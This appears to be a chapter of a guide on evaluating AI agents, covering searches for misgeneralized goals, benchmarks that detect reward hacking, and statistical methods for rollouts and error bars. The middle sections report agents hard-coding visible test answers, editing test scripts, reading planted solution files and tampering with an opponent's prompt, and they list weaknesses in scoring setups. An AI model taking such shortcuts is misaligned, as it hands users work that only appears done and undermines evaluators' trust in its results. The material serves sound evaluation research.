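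Testers can find some unexpected preferences by varying features without a theory about which ones matter. The map of 122 cheese positions would have exposed a preference for any part of the maze, including one that nobody had suspected. But this method only covers features that the simulator represents, so a simulator without carpets can't reveal a preference for blue carpets.

A second approach is to search for levels in which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods in which an automated adversary, given no description of the proxy, keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. In most of their experiments, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. They used the adversary to improve training, but an evaluator could run the same kind of search against a frozen agent.

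The experiments also show how the search can fail. An adversary that only chose among generated levels had few useful choices when distinguishing levels were rare, and none when there were no such levels. Letting it edit levels solved that problem only if the edits could create distinguishing ones. Regret is also hard to estimate, because it requires knowing the best possible return. In the task with keys and chests, one adversary used the highest return achieved so far as a substitute, and the resulting agents did worse than ordinarily trained ones. The search also assumes that the reward is correct in strange levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. A level with high regret may just be difficult, so the evaluator still needs controls and a check on where the agent went.

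Evaluators can also find candidates by looking for disagreement between models. Reddy and colleagues trained several reward models on the same labels and searched for trajectories on which the models' predictions differed most. They had to balance disagreement against realism, because an unrestricted search can produce trajectories that no user could understand. An evaluator could train ten delivery robots from different random starting points and look for buildings in which they take the same parcel to different rooms. However, this search will find nothing if all ten have learned the corner rule, because they will agree in every building.

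Evaluators may overlook some of the rules an agent could have learned, which matters much more when the agent passes than when it fails. A robot that leaves parcels in the wrong room has failed regardless, but passing shows only that a robot doesn't follow the particular rules that the test levels distinguished from the intended goal. Evaluators should therefore publish which features they varied and which they kept fixed, so that others can extend the tests.

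Evaluators would also benefit from knowing how often an overlooked feature matters. Shah and colleagues point out that many of the known examples of goal misgeneralization can't be used to estimate this, because researchers designed them to produce the failure. They suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stayed fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied. For the delivery robot, an evaluator could list 200 such features, pick 30 at random, and vary each in turn. If three of the 30 changed where the robot took the parcel, about 17 of the other 170 would probably do so too.

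## Testing whether the agent takes forbidden shortcuts

An agent that can read files and run code can often reach a goal without doing the work the user had in mind. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to write a program that calculates how many minutes a day a meeting room is in use, and the folder contains test cases with their answers. The assistant can write the program, but it can also copy the answers into its code or change the tests to accept anything.

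If the evaluator blocks access to the tests, an agent that would cheat and one that wouldn't may produce the same trajectory. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), changes that made the environments harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. Such changes make scores more trustworthy, but the lower exploit rate isn't evidence that the agents behave better, because only the environments changed.

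To test whether an agent takes forbidden shortcuts, the evaluator has to leave at least one available and record whether the agent uses it. One way is to give the agent some tests and hide others, since a program that only copies the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. Another is to plant a shortcut, such as a file containing the answer, and have the environment flag any use of it.

### Hidden tests in EvilGenie

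*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, used 154 hard programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. An agent had ten minutes to solve each one in a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, some test cases and a script for running them. It could read and change all four files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent.

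They also flagged any change to the test files and had judge models read the submitted code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

The main comparison covered three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outright cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude hard-coded answers in three submissions and Codex in one, and Gemini altered the test script once. Claude also submitted 30 heuristics, which are programs that handle many inputs without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

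The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. On these problems, Codex hard-coded answers in four submissions, Claude in three and Gemini in two. Some of the problems were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so it's debatable whether a user would object to the hard-coding.

Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Nine of the 14 were for problems with sound tests, and only two of those nine were reward hacks.

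The hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every visible and hidden test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Two of Claude's hard-coded submissions failed even the visible tests because they included only some of the answers. Checking for edits also produced false alarms, since Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after a correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

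GPT-5, given only the problem and the final code, did better as a judge. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. They concluded that judge models were highly effective in this setting and that hidden tests added little.

That conclusion is reasonable for short contest programs, but the evidence is limited. Only 12 of the 308 Codex and Claude submissions used to compare judges were confirmed cases. The researchers only spot-checked submissions that no method had flagged, so a hack that fooled every judge and passed the hidden tests would probably count as honest. They also note that other teams have had less success with judges, particularly on larger codebases.

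### An honest bug and a hard-coded answer

Suppose the office assistant's meeting-room program is run on two visible tests and two hidden ones. One version of the program adds up the lengths of all the bookings without accounting for overlaps. Another returns hard-coded answers for the two visible inputs and 0 for everything else.

| Test | Bookings | Correct minutes | Program with an honest bug | Hard-coded program |
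|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 9:00–10:00 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Visible | 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–11:30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Hidden | 14:00–15:00 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden | 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | 90 | 120 | 0 |

Both programs pass all the visible tests and fail at least one hidden test, so an evaluator who treats this pattern as cheating will flag both.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give real examples of each kind of failure from a single trained model in *Countdown-Code*. On one problem, the model wrote a general program that mishandled overlapping time intervals. On another, it wrote a program that hard-coded the answers for the two visible inputs and returned 0 for any other input. They argue that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

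The number of hidden tests a program fails helps distinguish an honest bug from hard-coding. The program with the honest bug fails one hidden test, and the hard-coded program fails both. In EvilGenie, every honest submission that failed any hidden tests failed only one. However, an agent can write a mostly general program with a special case for the one visible test it can't pass, and that program may also fail only one hidden test.

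The evaluator can also make a trivial change to a visible test. If the 9:00–10:00 booking moves to 9:15–10:15, the program with an ordinary bug still returns 60, while the hard-coded one returns 0. Reading the code would settle most of the remaining cases.

### Measuring cheating exactly, then looking elsewhere

Khalifa and colleagues chose a main environment in which honest mistakes can't be confused with cheating. The model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original numbers and target. A run counts as reward hacking if the model's version of the test passes but the separate check fails. An arithmetic error alone can't produce this result, because the original test catches wrong answers.

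The researchers first trained models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, then used reinforcement learning with the editable test as the reward. After this training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in more than 96% of runs.

Three of the trained models were then tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training. Each problem had up to three visible test cases, and the rest were hidden. A judge model decided which submissions were cheating, since no exact check was available. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with confirmed cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for a version of the model specialised in coding.

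The method of cheating changed. On the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always overrode the test, while on HumanEval the models hard-coded visible answers. An evaluator looking only for the trick from training would have missed the change.

Khalifa and colleagues leave out solutions that fail the visible tests, because they earn no reward and so can't show how the model obtained one. Including them would also make a model that fails everything look honest. But EvilGenie's hard-coded submissions that failed are a good reason to count unsuccessful attempts too, since a user who has forbidden copying the answers would object to the attempt even if it didn't work.

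### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut removes the need to infer from the finished program how the agent arrived at it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) wrap an ordinary environment in a program that every action has to pass through. This wrapper gives the agent extra actions, such as listing, reading and writing files in a mock file system, and places shortcuts among the ordinary files, but leaves the reward unchanged.

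Each shortcut *h* has a detector that takes the agent's observation and action and returns 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The detector can be a simple program, with no need for a judge, because the designers defined the shortcuts themselves.

Roth and colleagues applied the wrapper to 21 text games, with four kinds of hack:

- **Hidden solution:** A file contains the answer, such as the secret word in the guessing game Wordle. Reading the file raises the flag.
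- **Logical bug:** The game's code has a flaw that the agent can discover and exploit. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the game accepts a move that puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Reading the opponent's prompt:** In a two-player game, a file exposes the other player's private instructions.
- **Editing the opponent's prompt:** The agent can write text that the other player will receive on its next turn.

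### Hack rate and hack-free win rate

In these experiments a trajectory consists of *N* consecutive games, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. For the *n*th game, let *Hₙ* be 1 if the agent used any planted shortcut and 0 otherwise, and let *Wₙ* be 1 if it won. The two measures are then

$$\text{hack rate}=\Pr\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\geq 1\right)$$

$$\text{hack-free win rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Pr\left(W_n=1\mid H_n=0\right)$$

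The hack rate is the share of trajectories with at least one hack, so it depends on how many games a trajectory contains. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of hacking in each game, its hack rate would be 14% over three games (1 − 0.95³) and 40% over ten. Rates from trajectories of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

The hack-free win rate is the share of games the agent wins among those in which it didn't hack. Roth and colleagues present it as a measure of ability without hacking, but it can overstate that ability. Suppose an agent would honestly win five easy games and lose five hard ones, and it hacks in four of the hard ones. Its hack-free win rate is five out of six, or 83%, although it can honestly win only half the games. METR faced the same selection problem when it left out runs with cheating.

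### What changed the hack rate

Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on the full benchmark, with five trajectories of three games in each environment. The hack rate averaged 17.2% but varied widely.

| Kind of hack | Mean hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Logical bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
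| Reading the opponent's prompt | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Editing the opponent's prompt | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Average of all four | 17.2% | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for one kind of hack and the highest for another, so a model's average rate is a poor guide to whether it will take a particular shortcut. The samples are also small. The logical-bug figures come from about 25 trajectories per model, which gives each figure a standard error of around 10 percentage points. Developers have since released newer models, so the benchmark's method is now more useful than its ranking.

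In separate experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues made the games harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Most models hacked more often as the difficulty increased. An evaluator who uses only easy tasks may therefore see little cheating from an agent that cheats when it gets stuck.

Telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour lowered it further, but not to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini even hacked less when the prompt threatened to replace a model that lost.

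Another experiment ran three models through 20 trajectories each, with ten Wordle games per trajectory. The models often played several games before their first hack, but nearly always hacked again afterward. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which is stronger than the evidence supports. If half the trajectories had a hack in every game and the other half had none, the hacking rate would be 50% overall and 100% after an earlier hack, even if the first hack had no influence on later ones. Repeating a hack is also easier because the agent has already found the file. The result is still a good reason to test agents on several consecutive tasks, since a test of one game would often miss the hacking.

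The hack rate also depends on how easily an agent can find the shortcut. Two of the models read the solution in every trajectory when the prompt included its location, and in none when finding it required a search. Their low hack rates when the solution is harder to find are therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to use one they came across.

### Cheating, or an ambiguous instruction?

An agent that opens an exposed file may have misjudged what the user allows. The prompts for the main benchmark told agents to follow the rules of the game and gave them access to a file system, without specifying which files were off limits. Roth and colleagues argue that the hacks were deliberate because some models described their plan as cheating in their written reasoning, and because agents repeated hacks too regularly for chance to explain. But they accept that an agent might open a file out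 of curiosity. Repetition also doesn't rule out an honest misunderstanding, because an agent that thinks a file is allowed will use it again.

Few people who ask an agent to play Wordle want it to look up the word. It is less clear whether users object to such shortcuts in office work, because they may be glad if the assistant saves an hour by finding an existing solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to this kind of setting, with 89 tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. It puts each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent can open and records any access to those files.

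According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note's text, reprinted in an appendix, only explains what the files are for. With no further instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 34.5% of runs. In one run, also without further instruction, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution and used it. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. The monitor counts this run as a hack, just as it would if the agent had concealed what it did, but the difference would probably matter to a user.

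Roth, Bercovich and Efroni then added increasingly precise instructions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell to 15.9% with a general request to avoid hacking vulnerabilities, 5.7% with a warning about an information leak, and 0% with an instruction not to access files containing solutions or tests. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of what the monitor had flagged in this model. They are unlikely to explain the behavior of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still accessed the files in 16.3% of runs when told not to read that specific folder. Its rate had risen from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be due to chance.

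Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), however, a prompt about validity lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 57.1%.

An evaluator can separate disobedience from misunderstanding by running three versions of each task. The instructions permit the agent to use the file in the first, don't mention it in the second, and forbid it in the third. The first version shows whether the agent can find and use the file. The second shows what it assumes when the user hasn't said whether the file is allowed. The third is a distinguishing environment because it separates agents that follow the user's wishes from agents that only want to complete the task, which will use the file anyway.

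The prohibition has to cover every way of using the file. When the instruction was not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that running the programs in it might still be acceptable. "Solve the task without using anything in this folder" would be less ambiguous. But a precise prohibition only tests whether the agent avoids a shortcut the user already knows about, which is why Roth, Bercovich and Efroni consider the general request the most realistic condition. It makes sense to report the rates for both the precise prohibition and the general request, and to record separately whether the agent opened the file, used it and disclosed it.

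### Shortcuts in the test's own infrastructure

Evaluators also leave shortcuts open by accident. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) traces how a score is produced, from the agent's first look at its files to the recorded result, and identifies seven conditions that must hold along the way.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The agent can't see protected material | The answers are available online |
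| The agent can't change what the scorer relies on | The scorer's files are writable |
| Only the declared work reaches the scorer | The scorer picks up an extra file |
| The score comes from the scorer | The system reads the score from a file the agent controls |
| A crash or missing result counts as a failure | The system records a crashed check as a pass |
| Logs and leftover files don't reveal anything protected | A run starts with files from the previous one |
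| Passing means that the agent did the task as intended | The scorer accepts a correct result copied from the answers |

To find problems before a run, BenchShield builds a map of the test from its files and settings. The map shows which parts can read, change or pass material to which others. BenchShield then uses the map to trace the agent's control, protected information, failures and leftovers from earlier runs. For example, if the meeting-room answers could reach the assistant's folder, BenchShield would report that route. Language models add facts that the program can't work out, such as whether a setup file contains an answer, but they can't remove anything the program has found.

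Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on known exploits from three public benchmarks. After five scans of each task, it had found every link in 77% to 100% of the known exploit routes, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner, had found 23% to 94%. A single BenchShield scan found 66% to 95% on average, and it often identified the general type of weakness without naming the exact channel. A clean scan is therefore encouraging but doesn't rule out a shortcut.

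The existence of a forbidden shortcut doesn't show that the agent used it. In one task, agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same customer. One run matched them using the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public site, and both received the same score. BenchShield therefore distinguishes four verdicts: no problem was found, a shortcut existed but there is no evidence that the agent used it, the agent used or attempted a forbidden shortcut, and the evidence is insufficient.

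In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield gave a definite verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them. It cleared none of the exploit runs but wrongly flagged three honest ones. The test was easier than ordinary use because the exploit runs were replays of known cases and the honest agents on vulnerable tasks had been guided towards a legitimate solution.

Running the scorer in a separate environment removed the problem in 82% to 95% of the tasks exposed under each of the first four conditions. None of the six protective measures the researchers studied helped with the fifth condition or the last, which depend on how the scorer interprets a result.

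Closing a known shortcut may leave others open. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a repair that stopped agents from retrieving protected material from a project's stored history. The recorded exploit failed when repeated, so the repair seemed to work. But another copy of the material remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. An evaluator who repairs a test should therefore repeat the old exploit and then run agents afresh.

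Tests with planted shortcuts can also contain accidental ones. The detector covers only the planted shortcuts, so it records an agent that cheats in another way as honest. The measured hack rate is therefore a lower bound on all hacking, though it can overstate deliberate misconduct when the instructions are unclear.

### Do planted shortcuts predict natural ones?

A single model's cheating rate differs greatly between tests. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on EvilGenie and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. Luo and colleagues looked for cheating in successful runs on existing benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

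| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Shortcut | Rate | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no instruction | Planted | 34.5% | Runs that accessed the planted files |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Natural | 12.8% | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Natural | 68.3% | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
| EvilGenie | Visible, editable tests | At most 2% | Runs with reward hacking |
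| ImpossibleBench | Contradictory tests | 78% to 100% (range for four models) | Impossible tasks hacked |

The first two rows use the same underlying tasks, but the hack rate was higher with planted files. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Accessing a planted file counts as a hack, while Luo and colleagues require evidence that the agent used a specific trick, did so knowingly, and either affected the grade or meant to. Planting the answer also gives the agent an opportunity to hack that many of the original tasks lack.

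The models also rank differently on the two tests. Of the four that Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. So planted shortcuts don't reliably show even which model is more likely to cheat in general.

Agents may also take planted shortcuts earlier than accidental ones. When agents were given the general request not to hack, half of the first hacks on planted files came in the first quarter of the run. In the mostly accidental shortcuts that Zheng and colleagues studied, the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through, after legitimate work. An agent may come across a planted folder while looking around at the start, but turn to other shortcuts only after getting stuck. The comparison is loose because the tasks and definitions differ, and some of the exploits Zheng and colleagues collected came from agents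 that had been encouraged to find them. A folder full of answers may also be so convenient that a model identifies it as a possible test.

Natural shortcuts don't give a stable measure of a model's character either. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found that the share of compared tasks with confirmed violations fell from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, and from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. They don't attribute these drops to better alignment, because access to the network and to project history may have differed between the runs.

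Planted shortcuts are most likely to be informative when they resemble the ones an agent will encounter in use. For an office assistant, an old copy of a colleague's answer in a shared folder would be a better test than a folder labelled as solutions. Evaluators can copy many shortcuts from existing tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) told agents to look for shortcuts in 1,860 such tasks and confirmed that 331 were hackable.

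*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends reporting what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, how the evaluator decided what was a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. The exact wording of the instructions is also worth reporting, since changing it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's reward hacking rate from 34.5% to zero.

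## Running the rollouts and reporting uncertainty

The evaluator can run the agent once the criterion and the environments are ready. How the rollouts are set up determines which agent the result describes. The precision of the result depends on the number of rollouts and on how many of them share a building or a training run.

### Fixing the agent and the conditions

The evaluator turns off learning so that the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay the same in every run, and records which checkpoint they came from. For a language-model agent, the evaluator should also keep the instructions, the tools and the scaffold the same. The scaffold is the program that passes the model's tool calls to the environment and returns the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report that Devstral-2, one of three models they tested, solved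 63.5% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. If the model is hosted, the evaluator should also record its dated version, because the provider may update the model without renaming it.

The program that runs the policy can either sample from its action probabilities or always take the most likely action. The test should choose actions the same way the deployed agent will. If the delivery robot's policy assigns a 2% probability to barging into a meeting at each door, a test that always takes the most likely action will never reveal it. With sampling, the robot has a 64% chance of barging in at least once in 50 doors.

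Language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Runs at zero still aren't repeatable, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce differences. In one pair of runs at zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose a different verb. One run fixed the bug, and the other put its code in the wrong place.

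Time limits should be long enough to show behaviour that appears late. NVIDIA's *Evaluation*, a guide to testing simulated robots, recommends longer episodes than in training, such as 50 seconds instead of 30. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count runs that hit the time limit or end in a simulator crash. Rerunning only the bad runs would inflate the score.

Each run should start from the same state, without files, open doors or memories left over from the previous run. If the agent will keep its memory between tasks in real use, the evaluator can run a sequence of tasks and reset only between sequences. Each sequence then counts as one run.

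The log must contain everything the scorer will need. NVIDIA's software saves the robot's joint positions, speeds, commands and actions at every time step. That is enough to judge how smoothly a robot walks, but judging whether the delivery robot disturbed a meeting also requires a record of where the people were. Many simulators reset as soon as a run ends and may record the start of the next run in place of the final moment. NVIDIA's evaluator avoids this by using the previous frame.

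### An agent that went on learning

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a *CoinRun* agent that trained further after seeing levels with the coin moved. The agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trained in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, receiving no reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. From these images, the proprietary algorithm derived two hypotheses about what the reward had been for: getting to the right-hand end or getting the coin. In the main version of the experiment, a person looked at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent used that hypothesis as its reward for another 100,000 steps of training in levels with moved coins. Armstrong and colleagues then tested it on 50,000 other levels.

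| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses, with no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the human answer | 71.70% |

The script shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. With the same correction for accidental success used earlier for the coin-touching robot, the standard agent pursued the coin in about 8% of levels and ACE in about 36%. Both figures may be too high, because trained agents survive obstacles better than the script and so reach more coins by chance.

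ACE had not seen the 50,000 levels before, but unlike the standard agent, it had practiced with moved coins. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the exploration, the human answer and the extra training. This is a fair test of a learning system, but it doesn't show what a fixed policy does when it first encounters a moved coin. To test that, the evaluator would have to freeze the agent before the exploration. If users will get a system that adapts in this way, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times, with a different set of 50 levels each time.

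With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points. But Armstrong and colleagues report a single figure per agent, so a reader can't tell how much training the agent again would change that figure.

### Where the variation comes from

Results vary for three reasons. The same training method can produce different policies when run with different seeds, which set the random choices made in training. Environments differ in difficulty. The same policy can also behave differently in two runs from the same start.

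Which of these matter depends on the claim. An owner deciding whether to use one particular robot is judging a single policy, so the training seed adds no uncertainty. Engineers who claim that their training method produces well-behaved robots need to train several with different seeds. Whether the choice of test environments adds uncertainty also depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of tasks the benchmark represents, and notes that evaluators often fail to say which they are estimating. A held-out test is usually about the wider population, because the robot will work in buildings that weren't in the test.

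For one frozen policy with *K* runs in each of *n* randomly chosen environments, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a decomposition that amounts to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is the policy's long-run pass rate in an environment, and σ² is the variance between single runs in that environment. Adding environments shrinks both terms, while adding runs in the same environments shrinks only the second. If the delivery robot's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. With 300 runs in total, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is then 2.9 percentage points for one run in each of 300 buildings, and 5.8 points for ten runs in each of 30 buildings. A few repeats in a building can still show whether the robot fails there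 always or only sometimes.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. In his example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance with one run per question stays at 1/4.

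### Sixty ratings from three seeds

In the package experiment by Lee and colleagues, each alignment rate was the average of 60 ratings, 20 for each of three trained policies. If one policy happened to learn to kick the package, all 20 of its ratings would be low. The 60 ratings therefore contain less information than one rating for each of 60 separately trained policies would.

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested on language-model benchmarks. For groups of *m* observations, the effective number of independent observations is

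$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation ρ is 0 if observations from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. With *n* = 60 and *m* = 20:

| Correlation within a seed (ρ) | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3 |

Shared environments have the same effect. Qiu used school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants per template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Because an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes independent problems, it was about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same software project were much less alike than problems from the same template, so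 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The simplest remedy is to average within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. Suppose engineers train three delivery robots with different seeds and test each in a different set of 20 buildings. The robots behave as intended in 17, 15 and 13 buildings. Treating the 60 runs as independent gives a rate of 75%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 84%. Grouping by seed gives three rates of 85%, 75% and 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a standard error of 10/√3, or 5.8 points. With only three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 50% to 100%. Chance alone could explain the differences between these robots, but three robots are too few to establish that it does.

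Clustered standard errors handle groups of unequal size. The calculation adds up each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here *s* with subscripts *i* and *c* is the score of run *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the average score over all runs. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

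But the formula needs many groups. For the three robots, it gives 4.7 points, less than the 5.6 points from ignoring the groups. Resampling whole groups, another common method, is also unreliable when there are few. Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from separate earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised that rate to between 93% and 98% for average scores.

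If all three robots face the same buildings, runs that share a building are related, as are runs that share a seed. A mixed model, which has a separate term for each source of variation, can account for both. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models partly because they also estimate how difficult each test item is.

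### Intervals from a handful of training runs

Training is expensive, so researchers often use only a few random seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained agents with five methods, 100 times per method on each of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to see what a researcher with only a few would have concluded. They found that published median scores depended heavily on luck, and that reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs. One method that had looked worse than another in publications may have been better.

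"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends a stratified bootstrap when there are few runs. The evaluator resamples each game's runs at random with replacement, keeping the number of runs per game the same, and calculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the 95% confidence interval. Because the method pools the games, it works with about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. Publishing the random seeds lets others reproduce a result, but it doesn't show whether the method would work as well with other seeds.

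An evaluator needs to make two changes before using this method on an alignment rate. The procedure resamples runs but keeps the same games, so its interval doesn't cover uncertainty about new games. For a claim about new buildings, the evaluator should resample buildings as well. The evaluator should also replace the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend. It averages only the middle half of runs, which makes comparisons of skill steadier but discards the runs in which something went badly wrong.

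### Error bars for language-model agents

Tests of a large language model usually involve only one trained policy, so the concern shifts to variation between runs of that policy. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 trajectories. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A new agent that beats an old one by two points in a single run may therefore be no better.

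At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These calculations only cover variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. For an agent that solves about a third of them, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about two points to any estimate of its success rate on other tasks, and more runs on the same 500 won't reduce that error.

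When two agents face the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference in their scores on each task and then the standard error of the average difference. This cancels out much of the variation in task difficulty. If the two agents' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average difference is half what it would be if each agent faced its own set of tasks.

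NIST invited comments until March 2026 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers testing language models and agents. Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within the scope of the test.

### Intervals for pass-or-fail verdicts

If every run gets a yes/no verdict and the runs are independent, the interval depends only on the number of passes and the number of runs. The Wilson interval for an observed rate *p̂* in *n* runs is

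$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the delivery robot behaves as intended in 24 of 40 buildings, the rate is 60% and the interval runs from 45% to 74%. So 40 runs can't establish whether the robot does what the user wants more than half the time.

The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer here. But if the robot never fails during the test, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the robot were certain to behave perfectly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated results and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones for small tests. For small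 tests with grouped questions, where clustered standard errors also did badly, they favour Bayesian methods.

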